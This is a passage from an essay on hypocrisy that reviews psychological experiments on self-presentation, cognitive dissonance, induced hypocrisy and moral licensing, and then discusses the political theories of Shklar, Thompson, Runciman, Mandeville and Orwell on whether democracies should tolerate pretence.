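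Having an audience can also lead people to become what they pretend to be. A person who presents himself to others as calm or generous knows that they will remember it and expect more of the same. He will look foolish if he contradicts himself, so it is easier to become the person they expect. Dianne Tice tested this in 1992 by asking students to present themselves as having a particular trait, such as being outgoing, either anonymously or to someone who could identify them. The students who could be identified later described themselves as closer to the part they had played, and in one experiment they also behaved more in keeping with it when they thought nobody was watching. These changes appeared within a single session, so they may have faded. The parts were also mild and fairly neutral, and most people can remember being outgoing at times, whereas a habitual fraud would have more trouble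 remembering times when he was honest.

A third explanation is cognitive dissonance. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that a person who holds two inconsistent thoughts feels an unpleasant tension and tries to reduce it by changing his attitudes or behaviour. Elliot Aronson argued that this tension is strongest when people's actions conflict with their view of themselves as decent and competent. A man who thinks he is honest but praises a policy he dislikes can restore his self-respect by deciding that he likes the policy.

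Experimenters used to regard this as well established. They usually had students write an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt free to refuse were supposed to change their minds more, because they could not blame the experimenter. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the procedure with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who wrote against their own view moved towards the view they had defended, compared with people who wrote a neutral essay, but feeling free to refuse made no significant difference.

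The result gives Swift's argument some support that the theories would not. Festinger's and Bem's theories both predict that people acting under orders will not change, because they have an excuse for what they do. Yet the participants with little choice changed their opinions about as much as the others. Perhaps people find the arguments for a view more convincing after rehearsing them. If so, compulsory piety could have some effect on belief, though an opinion reported just after writing an essay is very different from a virtue.

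### Making people face the gap

After studying people who say things they do not believe, Aronson and his colleagues turned to people who fail to act on their beliefs. Aronson, Fried and Stone (1991), *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, tried to make college students feel like hypocrites. All the students wrote a speech in favour of using condoms every time. Half only rehearsed it, while the other half recorded it on video, supposedly for an AIDS-prevention programme in high schools. Within each half, the researchers reminded some students of occasions when they had not used condoms. Only the students who had both made a video and recalled their lapses had to face their own hypocrisy, and they showed less denial and a stronger intention to use condoms in future.

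People don't always act on their intentions, so in a 1994 follow-up Jeff Stone and colleagues gave students in the same four conditions the chance to buy condoms at a large discount. Of the students who had both preached and recalled their lapses, 83 per cent bought some, a significantly higher share than in any other group.

The researchers could not observe what the students did at home, but they could observe how long people showered at a pool. Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, studied 80 women leaving a university swimming pool in California during a drought. An experimenter who claimed to work for the campus water office asked some of them pointed questions about how long they showered. She asked others to sign a flyer for display on campus that ended "IF I CAN DO IT, SO CAN YOU!" A third group answered the questions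 and then signed, and a control group did neither. A second experimenter, who did not know which group each swimmer was in, timed their showers with a waterproof stopwatch.

| What the swimmer did | Average shower, in seconds | Turned the water off while washing |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the questions and signed | 220.5 | 14 of 20 |
| Signed only | 241.1 | 14 of 20 |
| Answered the questions only | 248.3 | 14 of 20 |
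| Neither | 301.8 | 7 of 20 |

The women who had done both showered for 81 seconds less than the control group, a reduction of about 27 per cent. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and their showers were not significantly shorter than those of the women who had only signed or only answered questions. All three groups were equally likely to turn off the water. Dickerson and colleagues suggested that signing the flyer or answering the questions had by itself made the women feel slightly hypocritical. Some of the effect may also come simply from being asked questions. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found that merely asking people what they intend to do changes what they do by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

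Later researchers have mostly confirmed that the induced-hypocrisy procedure works, but haven't settled why. Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies. Compared with control groups, people who went through the procedure had stronger intentions to follow the standard and followed it more in practice. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether it was the cause. The researchers also found signs that recalling one's lapses may be enough without preaching. Preaching seems to add something when experimenters make the standard vivid, but little otherwise.

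Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues describe a rival to Aronson's explanation in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*. On this account, people change because they find that they have departed from their group's norms. The researchers told French students that most of their fellow students disapproved of discrimination against people of foreign origin, that most did not practise it, or both. The students then recalled times when they had avoided, criticised or stared at a foreigner. Students told both things offered more time to an anti-discrimination group than those told only one, and were less inclined to leave out a black player in a computer ball game. The experiment had only 80 participants. But if the explanation is right, a professed ideal has more influence on hypocrites who believe other people live by it, and it would lose that advantage in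 a society of known hypocrites.

This research gives some support to defenders of hypocrisy, since people who had spoken up for a standard were more likely to act on it. But nearly all of them already believed in the standard. Every swimmer said she favoured saving water, and Dickerson and colleagues recommend the method for causes that people already support. The participants were more like Samuel Johnson's sincere but weak-willed author than Uriah Heep.

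They also had help that a successful hypocrite does without. As Fointiat (2008), in *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy*, describes the procedure, it combines a commitment to the norm with an awareness of having broken it, and the person then brings his conduct into line with what he preached. The experimenter supplied the awareness, much as the prophet Nathan did for King David. A hypocrite who deceives everyone has no Nathan, and if he also deceives himself he has nothing to feel uncomfortable about. (An institution that grows into its own talk must do so by some other means, since it has no feelings to relieve.)

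### Looking fair without being fair

Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied what people do when nobody confronts them. In experiments published in 1997 and 1999, they asked students to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant, who did not exist. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered no reward. The students were told that the other participant would think chance had decided. In the first experiment, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task, and very few said afterwards that this had been the moral way to do it.

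The researchers then told new participants that most people thought it fairest to give both sides an equal chance, for instance by flipping a coin, and provided one. About half of the students flipped it. About nine in ten of those who did gave themselves the better task, though a fair coin would have given it to them only about half the time. They also rated their decision as more moral than students who took the better task without flipping rated theirs. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires.

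Students still cheated when the sides of the coin were labelled to prevent confusion about what each side meant. But when students sat facing a mirror, those who flipped the coin gave the better task to the other person about half the time, as expected from a fair flip. The mirror made it harder for them to avoid comparing their conduct with the standard of fairness. Each group had only ten or so coin-flippers, and psychologists have become warier of effects from samples that small. Still, the result agrees with the induced-hypocrisy experiments. Flipping the coin gave the students the appearance of fairness, but it did not make them fair until something drew their attention to themselves.

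A show of virtue might even make later conduct worse. Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have behaved morally to be readier afterwards to do something immoral or otherwise dubious (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, 2015). In an influential 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had been able to reject openly sexist statements were later more willing to say that a job suited a man better than a woman. This matters for hypocrisy because words alone were enough to produce the effect. A man who has condemned corruption in a speech, for example, may feel that he has already done his part.

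The evidence for moral licensing has weakened under closer study. Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at about 0.3 of a standard deviation, but found that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. One method estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, and it put the effect at −0.05, which is practically zero. The other allows for journals preferring significant results, and it put the effect at 0.18.

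Ferguson and colleagues (2024) assembled 217 effect sizes from 31,242 participants. They covered moral licensing, in which people behave worse after a good deed, and the opposite tendency, in which people who agree to a small good deed become more likely to agree to a larger one. They found licensing reliably only when researchers measured later bad behaviour, not later good behaviour. A person who has just displayed virtue may therefore be slightly more likely to commit small wrongs, but there is little sign that he becomes less helpful. Licensing is probably too weak to show that pretending to be virtuous usually makes people worse, and the opposite tendency is not strong enough to show that it usually makes them better.

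### Wanting to be thought well of

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while Swift and Kant were thinking of years spent among people who expect good behaviour. *Natural Born Jerks?* (Westra and Kelly 2024) defends the idea on this longer scale. Its subject is virtue signalling, or expressing moral views in order to look good. The main example is an invented woman, Alice, who finds the arguments for veganism persuasive and suspects that her vegan friends look down on her. She announces her conversion online and enjoys the praise, but keeps eating meat in private. One day a friend catches her with a meat pizza. The memory of the friend's disgust stops her the next time, and after more struggles the craving fades and the thought of meat begins to repel her.

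For part of this story Alice is a hypocrite, since she accepts credit for a diet she does not keep. Many readers will think she became a vegan in the wrong way, because she wanted approval and feared embarrassment. Westra and Kelly trace this reaction to what they call the inside-out ideal, the belief that moral conduct should come from a person's own convictions, without any influence from what others think. They consider the ideal unrealistic, because nearly everyone cares about the opinions of others, and unattractive, because a person who did not care at all would be alarming to be around. People who hold it can also make perverse judgments. In one study they cite, participants preferred charitable acts by people who seemed not to care about reputation, even when those acts did less good.

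Their positive argument comes from research on self-control. Changing one's surroundings often works better than trying to suppress temptation, though people tend to picture self-control as a muscle and find using it more admirable. Someone who wants to stop drinking can stay away from bars. On this view, Alice has done something similar by talking in public, because other people now help to control her behaviour. Since her announcement, eating meat would damage her reputation. She has to defend veganism in argument, so she reads about it, and her leather jacket becomes an embarrassment. She also makes vegan friends, who serve nothing that tempts her at their dinner parties.

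This is why wanting approval can be an ordinary way to acquire a virtue. Westra and Kelly cite Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building. Children learn most of their manners to please others, and nobody considers those manners fake when the children grow up. But the argument depends on Alice taking on a demanding commitment that others can check. If she had announced her support for women's right to vote, she would have gained little praise and faced no new pressure, because hardly anyone disagrees and there is almost nothing for her to do.

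A cynic could object that Alice might eat vegan food in public and meat at home forever. Westra and Kelly answer that this would be too risky and take too much effort for most people, and that Alice, like most people, has some genuine moral motives alongside the selfish ones. The point about motives is fair, but it narrows their defence to people who half believe what they say. The point about risk is an empirical guess, and the risk depends on the vice. A secret meat-eater is easy to catch because friends share meals, but a tax cheat is harder to catch because few people see his tax return. On the signalling model, a low chance of exposure makes pretence worthwhile. Exposure also matters in their own story, where Alice begins to reform only after her friend catches her with the pizza.

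Westra and Kelly consider the inside-out ideal false as a description of how people become good, and often harmful, but they are not sure that Alice would have changed without it. Because her neighbours believe in the ideal, they distrust anyone who claims to be unusually good and watch her for lapses, which helps keep her from lapsing.

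## Shklar's case against exposing hypocrites

The Harvard political theorist Judith Shklar (1928–1992) thought that if a whole democracy watched for hypocrisy the way Alice's neighbours do, the watching could do more harm than the hypocrisy it uncovered. She made this argument in "Let Us Not Be Hypocritical", published in *Daedalus* in 1979, and reworked it as a chapter of *Ordinary Vices* (1984). Her subject was anti-hypocrisy, the practice of treating hypocrisy as the worst vice and making its exposure a main weapon of politics.

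### Why cruelty comes first

Shklar took the title *Ordinary Vices* from the sixteenth-century French essayist Michel de Montaigne, who called treachery, disloyalty, cruelty and tyranny our ordinary vices. Kirkus Reviews noted in 1984 that Aristotle, Aquinas and other major classifiers of evil had paid surprisingly little attention to cruelty. *Putting Cruelty First* (Shklar, 1982) explains why a Christian would rank the vices differently from Shklar. For a Christian, sins are offences against God, so pride, which rejects him, must be the worst. Shklar defined cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear, and saw it as a wrong done entirely to the victim. Someone who ranks it as the worst vice does not excuse it for any higher purpose, whether God's honour or the needs of the state.

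Shklar treated the judgment that cruelty is the worst vice as a choice that a person makes with reasons and in particular circumstances, and she did not try to prove it. Montaigne had looked into himself and found that the sight of cruelty revolted him. Walzer, in *On Negative Politics*, traces Shklar's own choice to the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century and to her escape from the Gestapo. Shklar also saw dangers in the choice. People who hate cruelty above everything, she thought, live in a state of outrage and may come to despise mankind, as Montaigne did when he declared animals our moral superiors. Or they may escape that contempt by crediting the victims of cruelty with virtues they do not have.

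Shklar's ranking removes hypocrisy from the top of the list of vices, where she thought it dangerous. *Hypocrisy in Politics* (O'Brien and Whelan, 2023) restates her argument that if hypocrisy were the worst vice, people could justify anything, including cruelty, as a way of avoiding it. A torturer who openly enjoyed his work would then be a better man than a timid official who professed mercy and sometimes failed to show it. The ranking also means that how serious a pretence is depends on what it helps people to do. Shklar admired Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French political philosopher, for objecting to dishonesty mainly because it makes cruelty easier.

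Shklar's politics follow from the same ranking. In her account, liberalism grew out of horror at the religious wars of early modern Europe. She called her version the liberalism of fear because its first aim is to protect people from cruelty by officials. In *Ordinary Vices* she described liberal government as government "for bad characters". It promised that freedom would remove the worst obstacles to trying to be good, but not that it would make people good. She thought a government that demanded more would bring back "pious pretenses and pious cruelties" without reducing vice. Swift's commissioners of morals are a fair example of what she feared, so she defended hypocrisy while rejecting one of the best-known schemes that other defenders had based on it.

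The philosopher Bernard Williams called *Ordinary Vices* wise and clever in *Resisting the avalanche*, his review for the *London Review of Books*. He observed that the book's liberalism and its ranking of the vices support each other. Liberal politics lead a reader to a particular ranking of the vices, and someone who already thinks cruelty more important than the others will be led towards certain political conclusions. This makes the book coherent but limits whom it can persuade. Shklar's essay on cruelty begins with a Catholic friend, a defender of political freedom, who asked her with some irritation why liberals must bring everything down to cruelty. He would have had little reason to excuse hypocrisy merely because it hurts people less. But he could have accepted her argument about what happens when people expose one another, which does not depend on the ranking.

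### How exposure breeds more hypocrisy

Shklar thought that liberal democracies were especially prone to charges of hypocrisy. They have no sacred ancestors or divine plan to justify them, so they depend on their moral promises, and the grander a politician's promises, the further his conduct is likely to fall short. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Hypocrisy Blind Spot* quotes her as writing that "Democracy generates disappointment, and a sense of always being deceived". She thought that deep disagreement about what is good, more than any increase in lying, explained why citizens of liberal democracies accuse one another of hypocrisy so often.

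Her examples concern war. One involves Thomas Becket, the twelfth-century archbishop of Canterbury, and the English barons. Becket no longer valued war as the noblest sport of gentlemen, while the barons were repelled by war for royal profit and power. Without a common standard, neither side could show that the other was wrong, so each looked for the other's psychological weak spot and accused the other of failing to live up to its own principles.

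In Shklar's modern example, a "hawk" who supports a war quarrels with a "dove" who opposes it. The dove says that the hawk talks of military necessity but cares only about his party's economic and political fortunes. The hawk answers that the dove is a moral show-off, hiding a private weakness behind fanatical public displays. They could call each other blind or stupid, but in wartime that seems too mild, and "hypocrite" is more offensive. Shklar thought the insult works because contempt for hypocrisy is the only thing they still have in common. Neither gives a reason for thinking the war right or wrong. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan quoted these passages in *Judith Shklar on hypocrisy* because they reminded him of American arguments over the Iraq war. He added that politicians and pundits routinely manufacture misleading charges of hypocrisy, so there are more charges than real inconsistency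 would produce.

An accusation of hypocrisy usually provokes another in return. A politician who calls his rival a hypocrite implies that he is not one himself, which gives the rival a reason to look for evidence that he is. He also raises the standard he has to meet. If he attacks an opponent for flying to a climate conference, reporters will start counting his own flights, and he will have to give them up or hide them. Shklar concluded that when opponents keep unmasking each other, "the general level of sham rises" and politics becomes a treadmill. She called the conflict between hypocrites and anti-hypocrites mutually enhancing, because each side provokes more activity from the other.

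The critic Sam Gee, in *Hypocrite Lecteur*, follows one such chain of accusations through recent literary journalism. Maggie Nelson complained that protesters who call offensive art "violence" confuse words with physical harm. Andrea Long Chu replied that Nelson did the same when she compared dividing people into safe and dangerous to a prison. A reviewer in the *New Yorker* then argued that Chu, who attacks liberals, is one herself. Gee admits that he is adding another link by accusing the accusers. Chu agrees with Nelson that offensive art is not literally violence, and her objection was to Nelson's consistency, so three rounds of argument did little to settle any question about art.

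O'Brien and Whelan develop Shklar's argument, focusing mainly on this shift from what someone proposes to whether he is fit to propose it. They say a charge of hypocrisy attacks a speaker's standing, his right to be heard on a subject, and leaves his claim untouched. Their example is an Oxford student who campaigned for the removal of a statue of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes while holding a scholarship that Rhodes had endowed. Some opponents treated this as a reason to leave the statue in place. But the scholarship has no bearing on whether a university should honour Rhodes, just as Johnson's timid traveller may be right about the benefits of the voyage.

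Other writers have described the same loss. Markovits, in *The Politics of Sincerity*, calls the search for sincerity a dangerous distraction from factual truth and from the ethical meaning of what politicians say. Baehr, in *Avoiding unmasking*, argues that people who habitually unmask others can no longer see a disagreement as principled, because they assume every argument hides a motive.

Finally, a politics that punishes hypocrisy above all else favours people who profess no principles, since they cannot be hypocrites. Similarly, when the penalty on the vegan organisation's dishonest applicants was raised, they stopped lying but went on eating meat. O'Brien and Whelan cite the philosopher Daniela Dover's point that people who tell others to practise what they preach are often more interested in stopping the preaching. Keeping quiet is much easier than reforming. Many democracies break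 the human rights standards they proclaim, and O'Brien and Whelan think it would be significantly worse if these countries escaped the charge of hypocrisy by giving up the standards.

Shklar also feared what exposing hypocrites does to the people who do it. According to Gambino's *Judith Shklar's Subversive Genealogies* (2018), she admired Nietzsche's brilliance in exposing moral hypocrisy but thought it had led him into a furious contempt for mankind and liberal democracy. Hannah Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), had blamed Robespierre's war on hypocrisy for turning his dictatorship into the Terror. Shklar did not think that every exchange of accusations leads to terror. Gee takes a milder lesson from her essay, that calling someone a hypocrite is at least better than killing him.

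Shklar's explanation of why people accuse others of hypocrisy is less secure than her account of the accusation's effects. She held that nobody makes the accusation in a society with some moral unity, because people who know that a man is evil have no time for his inconsistencies. Yet her own essay on cruelty mentions a long tradition of Christian reformers who used the memory of Christ and the Apostles to rebuke the Church, and their rebuke had force because they shared a faith with the clergy. Gee also finds the habit of exposing hypocrites strongest among people on the American left who agree about most things, and suggests that they turn to it because they have so little else to argue about. Deep disagreement may be one cause of the accusation, but it does not seem to be necessary.

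It is also unclear whether contempt for hypocrisy is common ground. O'Brien and Whelan discuss Larry Craig, a senator from Idaho who had backed measures against gay people and was caught soliciting sex in a men's bathroom. A supporter could see a man who believed in the right principle but was too weak to keep it, while an opponent could see proof that he had never believed in it. Both may despise hypocrites and still disagree about whether Craig was one. (O'Brien and Whelan cite Jordan and colleagues for the view that people find hypocrisy more readily in their enemies, but those studies did not compare friends with enemies.) If supporters and opponents do judge such cases differently, the charge of hypocrisy persuades fewer people than Shklar supposed and mostly strengthens existing dislikes, which makes it less effective against opponents but no less harmful to debate.

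### Pretending to respect one another

Besides arguing that exposing hypocrites has drawbacks, Shklar thought that liberal democracy needs a certain pretence. Its citizens are unequal in wealth, talent and rank, and many of them dislike one another, yet in everyday dealings they speak as if social standing made no difference to their opinion of each other. Foreign visitors have long admired this ease of manner in America, but Shklar did not believe it came from sincerity. Some people do not even think that everyone deserves a minimum of respect, and it mattered to her that most of these people behave as if they did.

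One of her examples was Benjamin Franklin, who described his methods in his *Autobiography*. As a young man he listed twelve virtues to acquire, then added humility as the thirteenth after a Quaker friend told him that people thought him proud and overbearing in conversation. He stopped contradicting people flatly and replaced words such as "certainly" and "undoubtedly" with "I conceive" or "I imagine". When he thought somebody was mistaken, he began by granting that the opinion might be right in other circumstances. He admitted that he had done well with the appearance of humility but had never had much success in acquiring the reality. He doubted that anyone could subdue pride completely, and remarked that if he ever did, he would probably be proud of his humility. Although he was a poor speaker, he believed that this manner had won him much of his influence with his fellow citizens when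 he proposed new institutions or changes to old ones.

Franklin was a hypocrite in the strict sense, since he let his colleagues believe he was more modest than he was. Uriah Heep feigned the same virtue, and both men used the pretence to get their way, as La Rochefoucauld would have expected. But Heep meant to ruin his employer, while Franklin's colleagues kept their dignity, had their opinions taken seriously, and could still vote against him. Someone who ranks vices by the suffering they cause can easily distinguish the two men, but someone who considers hypocrisy the worst vice has trouble doing so.

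Unlike Swift's or Kant's, this defence does not require Franklin to become humble. A shop assistant benefits from a snobbish customer's politeness whatever the customer is thinking, and the next customer will have learned the same manners, whether or not they have to fake respect. But some of this politeness is hardly hypocrisy, since, like Kant's small change, it deceives nobody. Shklar's case is strongest where the pretence deceives a little, as Franklin's did, because an honest but contemptuous man would behave worse there.

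People in public life also have to play parts. Times Higher Education, looking back at *Ordinary Vices*, took Shklar to mean that hypocrisy lets people wear masks and play roles, and that a liberal democracy would be wrong to take public measures to abolish it. Her model of the honourable role-player was Montaigne, who served as mayor of Bordeaux and wrote that the mayor and Montaigne had always been two people. He performed the office as a duty and did not pretend that it expressed his inner self. O'Brien and Whelan add that politicians who have to compromise will endorse some positions they do not hold. If voters demanded that every public act express a private conviction, only people who never compromise or who can convince themselves of anything would remain in politics.

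### Whom the tolerance protects

The powerful have more to hide and more influence over which standards everyone professes. For someone without money or office, quoting a ruler's words against him may be the only weapon available, as it was for those who held the Declaration of Independence up to slaveholders. A democracy that tolerated hypocrisy might therefore mainly protect the powerful. Other critics have called Shklar's liberalism as a whole complacent, a charge that Hall, in *Complacent and Conservative?*, attributes to misreadings of her work.

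Dennis Thompson, a political theorist and Shklar's colleague at Harvard, pressed the point about power in *Hypocrisy and Democracy* (Thompson 2004), an essay that first appeared in *Liberalism without Illusions* (1996), a volume on her work. He starts from the fact that hypocrisy is a kind of deception. Citizens cannot hold leaders to account without truthful information about what those leaders and their opponents have done and intend to do. No theorist had insisted on accountability more consistently than Shklar, so Thompson was surprised to find her "singing the praises of hypocrisy" and calling it one of the few vices that bolster liberal democracy.

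Separating the facts from the charge of hypocrisy answers part of this objection. When a government's chief medical officer tells the public to stay at home during a pandemic and then travels to her second home, voters should know about it. How they should respond is a separate question. O'Brien and Whelan would have critics name the underlying fault, which might be a lie, a double standard or mere weakness, and argue about that. Here the obvious complaint is that an official exempted herself from a rule she imposed on everyone else. That complaint is about fairness, and it would stand even if she had never spoken about virtue. Shklar's argument doesn't require journalists to suppress news of the trip. But O'Brien and Whelan's advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because the public often first notices a double standard when someone is called a hypocrite, and a careful description of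 the fault may attract no attention.

O'Brien and Whelan also argue that the powerful are not the only people who benefit from tolerance. Suppose that a politician campaigns against private schools while her own child attends one. She could clear herself by explaining that the child has severe disabilities and that no state school nearby can cope with them, but she would have to make the child's private information public. A woman who campaigns for abortion rights may likewise face demands to disclose her own medical history. Insisting on proof of consistency does the most harm to speakers with the most to lose from exposure. This does not answer the objection about rulers, but it shows that relentless unmasking would not reliably favour the weak.

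Thompson thought that critics worried too much about the hypocrisy of individuals and too little about institutional hypocrisy, the gap between an institution's stated purposes and what it actually does. A legislature might, for example, appoint a committee to discipline its members, fill it with people who need one another's votes, and let complaints lapse year after year. Everyone on the committee might sincerely believe in clean government, so a reporter looking for a hypocrite would find none, while the public went on trusting a safeguard that did not exist.

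Accusing institutions of hypocrisy avoids much of what Shklar disliked about anti-hypocrisy. An institution has no private life to expose, and critics can settle whether it does what it claims by counting complaints and penalties, without guessing at anyone's motives. The spiral of accusations can still occur, since each party can call the other's favourite agency a sham. But if they end up disputing the agency's record, they are arguing about the substance of politics, as Shklar wanted. I think Thompson's reply corrects her emphasis more than it refutes her.

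Shklar never defended hypocrisy that hides cruelty. In *Putting Cruelty First* she wrote that hypocrisy and self-deception must rank high on any list of vices that begins with cruelty, because they make cruelty easier. Her main example, like Montaigne's and Montesquieu's, was the Spanish conquest of the Americas, where the conquerors slaughtered people for gold while talking of converting them. She applied to them Montesquieu's bitter joke about a European who says he cannot suppose his victims to be men, because people might then suspect that he was not a Christian. The conquerors still honoured Christian charity in words, as the tribute claim would predict. But because they wanted to keep calling themselves Christians, they had a reason to deny that their victims were human, so their tribute to virtue made the killing easier.

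Montaigne and Montesquieu exposed this pretence without mercy, and Shklar admired them for it. She objected to people who expose hypocrisy simply because it is hypocrisy, whatever lies behind it. But putting cruelty first does not settle how much pretence citizens should tolerate about wrongs such as bribery, neglect and broken election promises, which can do great damage without being cruel in her sense. David Runciman thought this question needed a fuller answer than hers.

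## Runciman on which hypocrisies democracy can accept

In *Political Hypocrisy* (2008), based on lectures at Oxford the year before, the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman shared Shklar's worry about the constant exposure of hypocrites but doubted that people could mind hypocrisy less, as she advised. Philobiblon's *Reading Political Hypocrisy by David Runciman* gives his two reasons. First, people find hypocrisy repulsive when they meet it in person, because nobody enjoys being made a fool of. Second, anyone who dislikes hypocrisy can find it everywhere, so politicians will always be tempted to expose their rivals' double standards. Runciman concluded that people who cannot help minding hypocrisy should learn to distinguish its kinds.

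Runciman thinks democracy makes some hypocrisy unavoidable because voters expect a prime minister both to resemble them and to govern them. According to The Nation's *Liehards*, he credits the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes with seeing that a modern ruler plays a double role, as an ordinary person and as the one person with real power. A prime minister who poses with a pint in a village pub is pretending to some extent, but voters who rejected every candidate for doing such things would have few left to choose from.

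### Hypocrisy about hypocrisy

Runciman took his main distinction from the eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville. First-order hypocrisy is the everyday practice of dressing up vice as virtue, as when a minister who wants promotion says that he only wants to serve. Second-order hypocrisy means concealing the truth about that practice by pretending that the show of virtue is real. The minister commits it if he also says that he, unlike his colleagues, has no ambition and never plays a part.

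Reviewers differ on whether second-order hypocrites know they are hypocrites. David Willetts, then a Conservative MP, wrote in *To thine own self be true* (Prospect, 2008) that first-order hypocrites know what they are doing, while second-order hypocrites do not admit it even to themselves. In The Nation's account, the second-order hypocrite knows he is lying when he presents himself as the only respectable man in a crooked world. Runciman's definition covers both the man who deceives himself and the man who deceives only his audience, since each gives a false account of his own mask.

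RSA's *Do as I say, not as I do*, a report of a talk by Runciman, draws a different distinction, between personal and political hypocrisy. Personal hypocrisy is private conduct that contradicts a politician's public ideals. Political hypocrisy is hiding the realities of a policy to deceive the public, and Runciman thought that people's obsession with private conduct blinds them to it. His example of personal hypocrisy was Eliot Spitzer, who had prosecuted prostitution rings as attorney general of New York and resigned as governor in 2008 after news broke that he had used a call girl. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *What to Tell the Axe-Man*, asks why New Yorkers did not treat the prosecutions as mitigating. Spitzer may have been zealous partly because he knew how strong the temptation was, just as an alcoholic may see the value of a recovery programme more clearly than his sober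 neighbours.

Runciman thought that a politician who knows he wears a mask is usually safer than one who believes in his own sincerity. A politician who knows that his speech about sacrifice was a performance can still ask whether the policy works. If he believes the speech, he may treat his good intentions as evidence that the policy is right and his opponents' resistance as evidence that they are wicked. Kant had a similar worry when he told people to be merciless towards any illusion of goodness in themselves. But self-knowledge does not guarantee restraint. Uriah Heep knows his humility is false, and he uses it to ruin people.

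### Mandeville's counterfeit virtues

Mandeville, a Dutch physician who settled in London, published *The Grumbling Hive* in 1705. The poem describes a rich and powerful beehive that sinks into poverty and weakness after its bees do away with vice and become honest. He reissued it in 1714, with a commentary, as *The Fable of the Bees: or, Private Vices, Publick Benefits*. He reasoned that vain people give work to tailors and coachmen by buying coats and carriages, and that real virtue, which means conquering greed and pride, would leave many of these workers unemployed.

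Douglass (2022), in *Bernard Mandeville on the Use and Abuse of Hypocrisy*, treats hypocrisy as one of the vices that Mandeville thought a society could turn to good use. Mandeville declared it "impossible we could be sociable Creatures without Hypocrisy". His reasons start from self-liking, which Liberty Fund (2020) explains as an inflated opinion of oneself that needs other people's approval to sustain it. Mandeville distinguished it from the instinct of self-preservation. Two people who each believe themselves the more important will quarrel if they say so, but they get on better if each hides the belief and flatters the other. Mandeville imagined that "Skilful Politicians" had noticed this love of praise long ago and used it to civilise people, praising those who mastered their passions and shaming those who did not. Most people then learned at least to look as though they had mastered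 them.

On this view pretending to be virtuous is useful, and Mandeville reserved his scorn for people who denied that they were pretending. One target was the Earl of Shaftesbury, a philosopher who held that people's generous affections naturally lead them to seek the good of others. Mandeville called this idea of virtue "a vast Inlet to Hypocrisy", because a man who holds it can follow his own inclinations, give up nothing, and still count himself virtuous. He warned that once this becomes a habit, such people deceive others and become strangers to themselves. He was just as hard on Oliver Cromwell, who he thought had broken every law, human and divine, "under the cloak of Sanctity" to make himself great.

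Mandeville was more patient with ordinary politicians. In *Free Thoughts on Religion, the Church and National Happiness* (1720), he described them as scheming men of fashion who were bound to look like hypocrites to the public. Podularity, which carries an interview with Runciman, quotes Mandeville's answer to those who would wait for better politicians. He wrote that "the Places can't stand open", so the country must fill its offices with the people it can get.

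Mandeville is an awkward ally for Runciman in one respect. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The many paradoxes of Bernard Mandeville*, Mandeville thought people first fake virtue to win approval and then persuade themselves that they deserve it, and that society needs them to believe in the ideal they are faking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An 'inevitable' part of democratic life* notes that Runciman discusses Mandeville's view that people often forget they are being hypocrites and sincerely believe their lust is love. If so, nearly everyone is a second-order hypocrite some of the time, and society is better for it.

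Runciman's ranking can still hold if it applies mainly to people who manage the public performance. A guest who has come to believe in his own good manners does little harm. A party leader who believes his own publicity has, in Philobiblon's summary, succumbed to the thing he was supposed to control. He can no longer tell the claims he had checked from the slogans.

### Orwell and the gap between mask and face

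Runciman found that Orwell, though known as an enemy of hypocrisy, tolerated the English kind. In *The Lion and the Unicorn* (1941), Orwell described the hanging judge, a cruel old man in a wig who is a century behind the times but follows the law as written and will not take a bribe. Orwell acknowledged that English justice favoured the rich, but he thought people's continued belief in justice influenced how their rulers behaved.

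In a passage that Philobiblon quotes, Runciman describes an English upper class that claimed to deserve its position because it served the country. Most of the time its members did very little to earn that position, but in wartime they were willing to get themselves killed, even the Bertie Woosters, the idle young gentlemen of P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels. Runciman calls this a relatively innocent hypocrisy and traces it to the sentimentality of the working classes and the stupidity of those who ruled them. He adds that the play-acting helps to preserve the system because people take it seriously.

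This seems inconsistent with Runciman's preference for politicians who know that they are acting. Bertie Wooster does not know it, and his ignorance helps make him reliable, since a cleverer man might have found a reason to stay at home. Orwell's gentlemen seem excusable because they can still lose something by playing their part. That is a different test from self-knowledge, and a politician could pass only one of them.

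Orwell contrasted this with ideologies that do not disguise their pursuit of power. In Runciman's reading, fascism is imperialism that has become honest about power, though it still lies about other things. British officials claimed to govern India for the good of Indians. The claim was mostly false, but making it meant they could be embarrassed when they failed to live up to it. A conqueror who says that the strong may take what they like cannot be embarrassed in this way.

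*Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) takes the idea further. A hypocrite needs words with settled meanings, so that he can falsely claim to be just or truthful, and a private self that differs from the one he displays. The Party in Orwell's novel sets out to destroy both. Its slogans equate freedom with slavery, and its members practise doublethink, telling deliberate lies while sincerely believing them. Near the start, Winston Smith puts on an expression of quiet optimism before he faces the telescreen that watches him. He is a hypocrite, and the pretence protects what is left of his own mind. His torturers want more than obedience and continue until he loves Big Brother. The Nation discusses Runciman's book alongside Martin Jay's *The Virtues of Mendacity*, which defends this sort of lying by people whom a church or state is interrogating about their beliefs.

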